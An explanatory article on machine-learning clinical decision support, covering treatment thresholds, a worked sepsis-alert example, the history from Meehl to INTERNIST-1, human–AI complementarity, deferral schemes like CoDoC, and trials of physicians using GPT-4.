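# Machine learning as an aid to clinical decisions, with the clinician deciding

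## What does it mean for a model to inform a clinical decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Physicians and programmers have worked on it since the 1950s. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a range from simple reminders to complex risk prediction. The older kind follows rules that experts wrote, such as one that triggers a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. The newer kind uses machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from the records of past patients.

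Most such systems are built around a prediction model, which is a formula, sometimes a very large one, that uses facts about a patient to estimate something not yet known about them. The facts may be age, pulse and laboratory results, or the pixels of a scan. A diagnostic model estimates whether the patient has a condition now, such as a blood clot, and a prognostic model estimates whether something will happen later, such as death within 90 days. The output is usually a probability, though the clinician often sees something cruder, such as a coloured flag or a place in a list.

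Four kinds of system come up often. A risk alert recalculates a patient's risk as new results enter the electronic record, and interrupts the nurse or doctor when the risk passes a set level. These alerts often target sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader marks suspected disease on a scan. In the study *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents*, trainee doctors looked for hip fractures with and without such a system. An LLM adviser uses a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text, to answer questions and draft advice in ordinary language. In one design, the model takes the patient's history by text and sends a draft assessment to a primary care physician, who reviews it later and remains accountable for the decision. An allocation score ranks patients for a scarce resource, such as a donor liver.

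### From a predicted risk to a decision

A clinical decision is a choice between actions. It depends on predictions about what is or will be the case, and also on how good or bad the possible results would be. The treatment threshold, the risk above which treating is the better choice, links a patient's predicted risk to the decision whether to treat.

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. Treatment gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)H. Doing nothing counts as zero. The clinician should therefore treat when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, and solving for p gives the threshold:

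p* = H / (H + B)

With H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. A clinician who accepts these values thinks it is worth treating nine patients needlessly to treat one who needs it. A colleague who sets B at 2 has a threshold of 33%. The first clinician would treat a patient at 20% risk and the second would not, even if they agree about every fact of the case.

Data cannot settle that disagreement. Trials can measure how many deaths early antibiotics prevent and how often the drugs damage a patient's kidneys, but not how many damaged kidneys are as bad as one death, or how much a hospital should care about future patients who will face resistant bacteria. These are value judgements, and somebody makes them even if nobody writes them down. A company that ships a sepsis alert set to go off at 10% has in effect chosen a ratio of H to B, which the doctor on the ward inherits.

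The formula also assumes that the clinician knows what treatment would achieve, which a prognosis often doesn't show. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer patient for whom a model predicts two months of life. If the model learned from patients who had minimal treatment, intensive treatment may extend this patient's life. If it learned from patients who had the most intensive treatment available, the same treatment would add suffering for little benefit, and palliative care is the better choice. The clinician sees the same prediction in both cases. This ambiguity arises because treatment is not among the model's inputs, so the prediction reflects whatever care past patients received.

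A clinician may also draw the wrong conclusion from a surprising forecast. Suppose a doctor expects a patient to survive six to twelve months with treatment and believes that the model learned from treated patients, but the model forecasts two months. Either the records included untreated patients, in which case treatment may still help, or the treatment works less well than the doctor thought. In the framework that Nyberg and colleagues propose, the clinician first updates such beliefs and then treats if the expected gain exceeds a threshold that the clinician sets. They simulated this process with a simple linear model fitted to 1,000 past patients and a choice between two doses. A single mistaken initial belief could leave patients worse off than if the clinician had seen no prediction, even though the model had the correct form and the simulated clinician reasoned perfectly. The simulation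 shows that this can happen, but does not measure how often it happens in practice.

### A sepsis alert on 1,000 patients

The quality of the predictions is a separate matter and takes several measures to describe. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and uses an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The sensitivity means that the alert flags 80% of the patients with sepsis, and the specificity means that it leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged.

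| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The alert flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it. A doctor who responds to all 135 alerts will find sepsis in 40 cases, or about 30%. This share, called the positive predictive value, is what the doctor experiences. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have sepsis, which is 855 of 865, or 98.8%.

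Only about three in ten alerts are correct, fewer than people tend to expect when they hear "80% sensitive and 90% specific", because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 19 to 1. A small error rate in the larger group produces more alerts than a high success rate in the smaller one. Predictive value therefore changes with how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same alert would catch 8 of them and flag 99 others, so about 7% of alerts would be correct. In an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, two thirds would be correct. To estimate the burden of false alarms, a hospital needs to know how common sepsis is among its own patients as well as the manufacturer's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

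Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The alert classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly (89.5%), but software that never raised an alert would be right for 95% of them.

The value of the alert again depends on H and B. Suppose the staff treat every flagged patient and nobody else. With H = 1 and B = 9, the net benefit over treating no one is 40 × 9 − 95 × 1 = 265 units, while treating all 1,000 patients would lose 500. With B = 2, the alert loses 15 units (80 − 95), and the hospital would do better to switch it off. In practice, an alert more often leads to further assessment than to drug treatment. The harm of a false alarm is then a blood test and a few minutes of a nurse's time, so a much lower threshold makes sense.

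Lowering the alert's threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the system flags more patients who are sick but also more who are well. Raising it does the reverse. A better model improves this tradeoff, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

The threshold rule also needs calibration, which is agreement between predicted risks and how often the event occurs. Of ten patients given a 30% risk, about three should have the event. Suppose a model assigns a 10% risk to a group of patients of whom only 4% have sepsis. A clinician with a 10% threshold would treat them, although at the true risk each treatment has an expected value of 0.04 × 9 − 0.96 × 1, or −0.6. A poorly calibrated model may still rank patients well. For example, halving every correct risk would make each figure wrong but leave the order of patients unchanged. A clinician could still use the model to decide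 whom to see first, but not to compare a patient's risk with a threshold. A calibrated model can also fail to distinguish between patients, as it would if it gave all 1,000 the average risk of 5%.

### How much the software leaves to the clinician

Systems with equal accuracy can differ greatly in what they are allowed to do. The least autonomous only show information, such as a sepsis risk on the chart for anyone who opens it. A more autonomous system recommends an action, such as taking blood cultures and starting antibiotics. The next level of system places the order itself but gives a clinician a few minutes to cancel it. A fully autonomous system acts without a clinician reviewing the individual case.

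Decision support includes software that shows a clinician information or recommends an action. Software that acts unless a clinician stops it is a borderline case, because a clinician who is busy or absent has in effect agreed. Software that acts alone is not decision support, but people compare decision support with it to measure the value of keeping a clinician in charge. Regulators apply their own legal tests to decide what counts as decision support.

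Designers of decision support also choose how strongly it presses the clinician to respond. In a 2024 preprint, *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support inside electronic health records, 96 of which used alerts. An active alert interrupts the clinician, while a passive alert has to be clicked on. An active alert can be a soft stop, which is easy to dismiss, or a hard stop, which blocks further work until the clinician responds. Eighty of the trials used active alerts, and 19 of those included a hard stop. One other trial changed the default order in which medications appeared, and another removed options from the clinician.

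A hard stop makes some choices more laborious than others, but it does not make software more autonomous, because the clinician still chooses. Repeated interruptions also lead clinicians to stop reading alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue, which Chen and colleagues found only 14 trials had measured. Their review is a better guide to how hospitals deliver advice than to machine learning, because 84 of the trials tested systems that encouraged clinicians to follow existing guidelines.

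A system can have more influence than its formal position on this scale suggests. In the sepsis example, the clinician makes the final decision about the 135 flagged patients. For the other 865, the system gives no advice to accept or reject, and a clinician who has come to rely on the alert may not look for the 10 sepsis cases among them. An allocation score has a similar effect, because a patient ranked low may never be discussed, whatever the reason for the ranking.

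### Meehl, the early programs and the "Greek Oracle"

The question of whether a formula should inform clinical judgement predates modern computers. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing predictions made by an expert weighing information about a person in his or her head with predictions made by combining the information in a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to academic success. He later concluded that the formula had done as well or better in every one, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible and the clinicians in several studies had extra information. The appraisal *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits him with showing, against many objections, that the choice between the two methods was a real problem and needed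 study.

Later research mostly supported Meehl. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a review of 136 studies from many fields. No more than 5% of them favoured the clinician.

Meehl allowed for an exception, now known as the broken leg. In the example given in the biographical article *Paul E. Meehl*, a formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not include this fact, and the clinician rightly concludes that the man will stay at home. Overriding the formula is sound here because the clinician can be nearly certain of the fact, and the fact makes the outcome nearly certain. Meehl warned that mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence, and so are rarely justified in overriding a valid formula. It is less clear that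 this applies to physicians. A doctor at the bedside can see that a blood sample came from the wrong patient, or that a racing pulse followed a walk up the stairs, and such facts may be more common on a ward than in a psychologist's office. Meehl's comparisons also tested the clinician against the formula, not a clinician who had seen the formula's prediction.

Physicians began to build such aids soon afterwards. *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002) begins with a 1959 article in which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued that medical reasoning combines logic with probability and that computers could assist with both. Homer Warner's group applied the idea to congenital heart disease in 1961. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program for acute abdominal pain that calculated the probability of each likely disease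 from the patient's symptoms and signs.

The Leeds team tested the program in 1971 on 304 emergency patients. Its leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. It identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. The team kept the output from the surgeons during the trial, so this was another comparison of the kind Meehl described. But the program still depended on clinicians, because it worked from a doctor's examination findings. Its designers likened it to a stethoscope, which extends a doctor's hearing but which the doctor can disregard. In a later study, clinicians who used the system and received feedback from it raised their unaided accuracy from 73% to 84% within five months, but their accuracy fell again once the feedback stopped.

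Other groups tried to capture the reasoning of an expert. The best-known attempt for general medicine was INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, explains how it worked. For each disease, contributors read 50 to 250 articles and listed the findings that doctors had reliably reported. Each finding had two scores. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, similar to a positive predictive value. The "frequency", from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease had the finding, which corresponded to sensitivity. For alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice had an evoking strength of 1, because the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice, and a frequency of 3, because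 about half of patients with the disease are jaundiced.

INTERNIST-1 performed impressively on difficult published cases, but almost nobody could use it in practice. Each case took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes and required an account on a computer facility at Stanford. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few medical AI programs, if any, were actively advising physicians.

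Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed part of this failure on the ambitions of the early developers, including themselves. Under the oracle model, the physician brought a case to the program, answered its questions and received a verdict. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, endorsed the criticism, arguing that the model wasted physicians' special skill in observing patients and gave them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case. Miller's history adds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, so few need a machine to make the whole diagnosis.

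The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, kept the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base and turned it into a set of tools that answered within seconds or minutes. A doctor could ask which findings would best confirm a suspicion of lupus, or enter their own diagnosis and get back a list of the findings it explained, the expected findings that were missing, and useful next steps. Miller described the clinician as the "pilot". Because the aim was for clinician and program each to do better than they would unassisted, he concluded that evaluators should test the two together instead of running the program on cases alone.

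## When can a clinician and a model together do better than either alone?

Miller's proposal to test the clinician and the program together leaves open what would count as success. A doctor might decide better with a program than without it and still do worse than the program would have done alone. A stricter standard, complementarity, requires the clinician and model together to decide better than either does alone.

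### One hundred cases

Suppose a clinician and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, for 100 patients.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Clinician wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If the clinician and the model keep every answer on which they agree, they get 65 cases right and 5 wrong. They disagree on the other 30, and each one the clinician settles correctly adds one to the score of 65. Tossing a coin would settle about 15 correctly, for a score of about 80, which beats the clinician alone but not the model alone. Always accepting the model's answer settles 20 correctly, for a score of 85, so the clinician has to settle more than 20 correctly to beat the model. Settling all 30 correctly would give only 95, because both are wrong in 5 cases and there is no disagreement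 to prompt a second look.

The joint score can also be calculated from the model's 85. Each correct override adds one case and each mistaken override subtracts one, so to beat the model alone, the clinician's overrides must be right more often than wrong. That is hard here, because the model is right in two thirds of the disagreements. Suppose the clinician overrides 8 of the 10 answers that only the model gets wrong, but also 8 of the 20 that only the model gets right. The correct and mistaken overrides cancel, and the score stays at 85. Reducing the mistaken overrides from 8 to 3 would raise it to 90.

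How much the pair can gain depends on how often the clinician and the model err on the same cases. If the model's 15 errors were all among the clinician's 25, the clinician could not correct any of them, and the pair could get at most 85 cases right. A less accurate model that erred on different patients from the clinician might help more.

The clinician also needs some way to tell whether their own judgment or the model's prediction is right. The most obvious way is to have information that the model lacks, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) mentions what a doctor learns from talking to the patient, which is hard to turn into data. Confidence can also help if the clinician tends to feel surer when right than when wrong.

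### Formal conditions and seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this counting argument into a theorem with two conditions. Human Correction holds if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where the clinician overrides it. Algorithmic Correction holds if the clinician's original answer is wrong in more than half of the cases where the clinician switches to the model's. Provided that the final decision always keeps an answer they both gave, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when both conditions hold. If the model is more accurate than the clinician, Human Correction alone is enough. The proof does not depend on how the clinician reasons or how the model works.

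Campagner and colleagues examined seven diagnostic studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Clinicians and the AI system together did better than either alone in the first three studies listed here.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
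| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Endoscopy for ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy for small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy for bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |

Clinicians' correct overrides of the model outnumbered their mistaken ones in the three successes and in none of the failures. The conditions follow from arithmetic, so the results could hardly have been otherwise, but the data show how often clinicians fail to meet these conditions.

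In 26 cases in the X-ray study, clinicians abandoned an answer that the AI shared. They went from right to wrong in 16 cases and from wrong to right in 10, a net loss of 6 correct answers. Under the general version of the theorem, the pair still does better than either alone if the net gain from overriding the AI and the net gain from adopting its answers are each larger than this loss. In this study, those gains were 36 and 33.

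The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues see a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages clinicians from correcting it. Their counts better fit the explanation that clinicians in the failures too often rejected correct advice. These clinicians resisted bad advice well, keeping their correct answers about 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. But they also kept their wrong answers 59% to 84% of the time when the AI was right, compared with only about 20% in the X-ray and colorectal studies, which had the largest gains.

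Those two studies were also the only ones to use working AI systems. The other five simulated the AI, so each study's design determined the pattern of the AI's errors. The X-ray result rests on only 12 images. Because the seven studies differ in so many ways, they cannot establish whether the AI's accuracy caused the failures.

### Showing advice, and what the clinician believes about it

All seven studies used ordinary decision support, the most common arrangement. The clinician should follow the model's advice unless their own answer is more likely to be right in that case. Controlled trials have measured how well clinicians do this. Simulations by Nyberg and colleagues showed that doing it well requires accurate beliefs about the model.

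A simplified version of their numbers shows how one false belief can do harm. In the simulated population, an average patient would live 4 months without chemotherapy, and each unit of the drug adds one month. Past doctors gave such patients about 12 units, so an accurate model predicts 16 months. The clinician must choose between 10 and 20 units for a new patient. The higher dose would actually add 10 months, and the clinician will give it if it seems likely to add more than 5.

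Suppose the clinician starts with the correct belief about the drug but thinks that past patients received 30 units. They would expect a prediction of 34 months, but the model predicts 16. They conclude that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit, so raising the dose from 10 to 20 units would add only 4 months. The clinician therefore gives 10 units, and the patient loses ten months of life. Without the prediction, the clinician would have given 20 units, because the mistake about past doses affects the decision only when the clinician uses it to interpret a prediction. A smaller mistake might have done no harm. If the clinician had believed that past patients received 20 units, the estimate would have fallen to 0.6 months per unit, which still favours the higher dose.

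Predictions can also correct a false belief. A clinician who underestimates the drug's effect but knows the past doses can infer from the same forecast that the drug works better than they thought. In the simulations, such clinicians made better decisions with the model than without it.

Calibration does not prevent the harm, because 16 months is an accurate forecast for patients who receive the same care as past patients. Nyberg and colleagues recommend that developers document how the patients in the data were treated and that hospitals train users accordingly. They also suggest that, before installing a model, a hospital could ask clinicians about their beliefs and simulate the resulting decisions. Researchers would first have to check the simulation's assumption that real clinicians revise their beliefs roughly as the simulated ones do.

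### Deferral

Other designs rely less on the clinician's judgement of the model. Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to the model and the rest to the clinician. In its simplest form, the clinician takes the case when

P(clinician is right) − P(model is right) > c

where c is the cost of the clinician's time. A hospital that would accept one extra error to save its radiologists 50 readings has set c at 1/50, or 0.02. Suppose that on a certain kind of scan the model is right 90% of the time and radiologists 91%. The difference is less than 0.02, so the model's answer stands. On another kind, the model is right 70% of the time and radiologists 85%, so a radiologist reads the scan. Nobody has to know who is right about a particular patient, only who tends to be right about patients of that kind.

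Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe a medical system of this type called CoDoC, developed by researchers mostly at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. It sorts scans by the confidence score that an existing diagnostic model gives them. The developers took past cases with a known score, clinicians' reading and true diagnosis, and estimated how accurate the model and the clinicians were at each score. They smoothed these estimates because cancers are rare in screening (one training set had only 243 cancers in 12,169 cases). CoDoC defers to clinicians in the score ranges where they did better, and they read those scans without the model's help. Its rule weighs sensitivity and specificity but does not account for clinicians' time. Because CoDoC needs only the score, a hospital could add it to a commercial product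 without altering the product.

The main test of CoDoC used the mammograms of 25,856 women from the British screening programme, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In that programme two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. The preprint reports that CoDoC could cut false positives by 25% while detecting as many cancers, and reduce the clinicians' workload by 66%.

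At another setting, CoDoC raised sensitivity from the readers' 67.6% to 71.0%, while specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues count that specificity as no worse, because their comparison allowed a margin of five percentage points. Among the women in the test, however, the change would detect about 14 more cancers and cause about 250 more false alarms. Deciding whether that is an improvement requires weighing benefits against harms, as setting the treatment threshold does.

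A deferral rule can only work if the model's confidence score helps distinguish the cases to leave to the model from those to pass to the clinician. The developers also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of them. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

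In these tests, the developers combined the model's outputs with readings that clinicians had made years earlier, so no radiologist worked with CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. Radiologists might read scans differently if they knew they were seeing only the difficult ones.

Later studies tried related ways of dividing the work. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) describes a retrospective analysis of more than 41,000 Dutch mammograms, in which a hybrid strategy kept detection and recall rates close to those of standard practice. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports stronger evidence from a prospective study. Radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, and the cancer detection rate rose by 15%. The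 recall rate rose by nearly as much, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

This kind of deferral goes beyond decision support as defined here, because no clinician reviews the cases the model keeps. If a clinician knows something that would change the answer in one of those cases, they have no chance to use it.

### Restricting the options

Another approach leaves every case with a person but removes some of the choices. The model provides a prediction set, a short list of diagnoses, and the clinician must pick one from it. Straitouri and colleagues extend the idea to a series of actions. Their system scales the scores of the available actions so that the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then keeps every action that scores within ε of the best. If four actions score 1, 0.85, 0.3 and 0, setting ε at 0.2 leaves the first two. Raising ε from 0 to 1 takes the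 person from no choice to a free choice. The system also adds a small random amount to the scores of all but the best action, which makes results change smoothly with ε. The designers can then find the best value of ε by trying several with real users.

Under this arrangement, people do not have to judge when to trust the model. The list leaves out many of the worst options, and they can use what they know to choose among the rest. Straitouri and colleagues tested it on 1,600 people who played a game about containing a wildfire. Players using the system scored about 30% higher than unaided players and over 2% higher than the AI alone. They therefore achieved complementarity, but by a small margin, and the players were not clinicians and the game did not involve patients.

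The model could leave the right answer off the list. Longer lists make this rarer, but they also prevent fewer of the clinician's own errors. For a yes-or-no question, the method amounts to deferral, because a list with one answer leaves the decision to the model and a list with both leaves it to the clinician. The method is more useful when there are many possible answers, as in diagnosing a fever or choosing an antibiotic.

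### Pooling independent opinions

The clinician and the model can also answer separately, and a formula then combines their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 responses to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five LLMs (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

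Their formula gives a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, then multiplies these points by a weight that reflects the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pulmonary embolism and then heart failure. Pulmonary embolism gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 points, pneumonia gets 1 and heart failure gets 0.6, so the group's leading diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

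Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and a combination of all five beat 85% of the physicians. Adding one physician's answers still improved the results of every model. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, which happened in 34% to 54% of cases depending on the model, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician missed the diagnosis, which happened in 49% of cases, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a physician was a better check on a model than a second model was.

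A physician and a model can complement each other even when neither has information the other lacks. The physicians and models had read the same text, but combining their answers helped because they made different errors. There are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers are spread across many of them, while correct answers add support to the same one.

Pooling helps less on a yes-or-no question. In the 100-case example, a weighted vote between the clinician and the model would always follow the model, so the pair would score 85, the same as the model alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that, in general, no rule can do better than both members if it uses only their overall accuracy. A pool of two therefore needs more information, such as ranked lists or a measure of each member's confidence in the particular case.

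The teams in the diagnosis study were simulated, and none of the physicians saw a model's answer or had to decide what to do about it. An editorial board chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded very easy and very difficult ones, so Zöller and colleagues think the measured gain is probably an upper bound on the gain in practice. Developers have since replaced all five models, and the newer models' errors may overlap with physicians' errors to a different degree.

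A hospital using the method would have to record the physician's diagnosis before revealing the model's, since a physician who has read the model's list no longer gives an independent opinion. Asking several physicians about every patient would be expensive, so Zöller and colleagues suggest seeking another physician's opinion only when the first disagrees with the models or has little confidence in the diagnosis.

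### Whether complementarity is the right yardstick

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers expect too much of complementarity. One objection is that it has little theory behind it, which the theorem by Campagner and colleagues partly answers. Another is that nobody can observe it while a decision is being made, because calculating it requires the correct answers. The theorem does not solve this problem, since checking its conditions requires those answers too. Complementarity may also disappear when a company updates the model or clinicians change how they use it.

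They also object that the standard is only relative. A clinician who is right 40% of the time and a model that is right 45% of the time achieve complementarity if together they reach 50%, which no hospital should accept. The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse than the model or the clinician alone. Finally, the test does not measure the size of the gain or the effort it took. In the 100-case example, a pair that scores 86 passes even if the clinician spends twice as long on every patient, while a pair that scores 84 fails even though it makes nine fewer errors than the clinician would alone.

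Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity, where a team outperforms each of its members working alone, as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. A patient or regulator deciding whether to accept a team's conclusions could consider its record of complementarity alongside other evidence, such as whether its performance holds up after software updates. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report how much time, training and monitoring each gain in accuracy required.

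This correction is sensible, since the size of a gain matters more to patients than whether it passes a yes-or-no test. But comparing the pair with the model alone still shows whether the clinician's involvement improves accuracy, which a comparison with the unaided clinician does not. If the pair gets 82 of every 100 cases right and the model alone would get 85, involving the clinician results in three fewer correct answers, and the hospital needs some other reason to do it.

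## Do clinicians decide better with a model in controlled tests?

Researchers can test a deferral rule or a pooling formula on old records, but to learn what clinicians do with a model's advice, they have to give clinicians the same cases with and without the advice and score the answers. Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written cases rather than their own patients. Clinicians with a model usually score higher than clinicians without one, but seldom higher than the model alone.

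### Diagnosis with GPT-4

Several later experiments respond to a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran in late 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They recruited 50 American physicians in general specialties and randomly assigned half to use GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI had released that March, through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Both groups could consult their usual references, such as Google. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had written each answer.

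The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, which, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* points out, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the cases.

The 92% is the share of marks earned, not the share of patients correctly diagnosed. A correct final diagnosis earned 2 points, while listing the findings for and against three candidate diagnoses could earn 12. This favours a model that can write out a full list in seconds over a doctor with about ten minutes per case. On the final diagnosis alone, the GPT-4 group had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) is too wide to show whether GPT-4 helped.

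Nobody measured why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suspect the physicians' prompts were the reason. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training and 29 of the 50 used LLMs less than once a month. *Augmentation or erosion* lists other possible reasons, such as physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

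In a British replication by Healy and colleagues, 22 physicians each answered questions on four cases, two of them with an LLM. They averaged 73.7% with it and 66.3% without it, but still scored 21.3 points below the LLM alone. According to the logs, they put only 30% of the case questions to the model, so part of the shortfall came from questions on which they had no advice from it.

### Treatment decisions

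Largely the same researchers ran a second trial with GPT-4 between November 2023 and April 2024, this time on deciding what to do for a patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) gives the example of a 2 cm nodule found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. Such a nodule is often cancer, but the right plan also depends on the patient's circumstances. It might be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or repeated scans if the patient has a short life expectancy for other reasons.

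In the trial reported in the preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians worked on up to five cases, which were revealed in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after statistical adjustment. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. Each score is the share of available points on very thorough lists of acceptable answers drawn up by expert panels. The preprint explains that there is no pass mark, so these percentages do not necessarily indicate poor performance.

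Doctors using a chatbot scored about the same as the chatbot alone. The comparison is imprecise because it uses only 25 sets of answers from GPT-4 working alone, and the data are compatible with a gap of several points in either direction.

The gain over unaided doctors is better supported, but longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from 6.5 to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case. The graders took no points off for wrong answers, so copying in extra suggestions could raise a doctor's score but not lower it. A separate rating of possible harm gives some reassurance, since raters saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

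Physicians came much closer to GPT-4 on treatment than on diagnosis, and it is unclear why. The treatment questions often had several acceptable answers, so doctors could add an item from the chatbot's list without giving up their own opinion. A diagnosis more often forces them to choose between their answer and the chatbot's. This may explain the difference, but the trials were not designed to test it.

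### Whether the model or the doctor goes first

If physicians ask a chatbot too little, or ask badly, a designer can build the prompts into the software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) did this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by customising GPT-4 with written instructions. They tested the customised model on 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same six cases and scoring as the first trial.

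When the AI gave the first opinion, the physician pasted in the case, read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then answered. When the AI gave the second opinion, the physician answered first using conventional references, pasted in the case and those answers, read the model's assessment, and then kept or revised the answers.

In both workflows, the system could also produce a synthesis, a table that listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique with the evidence for and against. The physician could then question the model about anything in the table. Decision support usually gives only the model's recommendation, leaving clinicians to work out where it differs from their own judgment and why.

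Physicians averaged 85% when the AI's input came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% when they used only conventional references. The model alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%. The differences between the two workflows, and between either workflow and the model alone, could easily be due to chance.

The last column of this table shows how far the physicians in each trial moved from their unaided score towards the model's.

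| Test | Without model | With model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Treatment decisions, ordinary chatbot | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The shares are rough because the first row uses medians while the others use means, and because every score for the model alone comes from 30 or fewer sets of answers. None of the arrangements reached complementarity.

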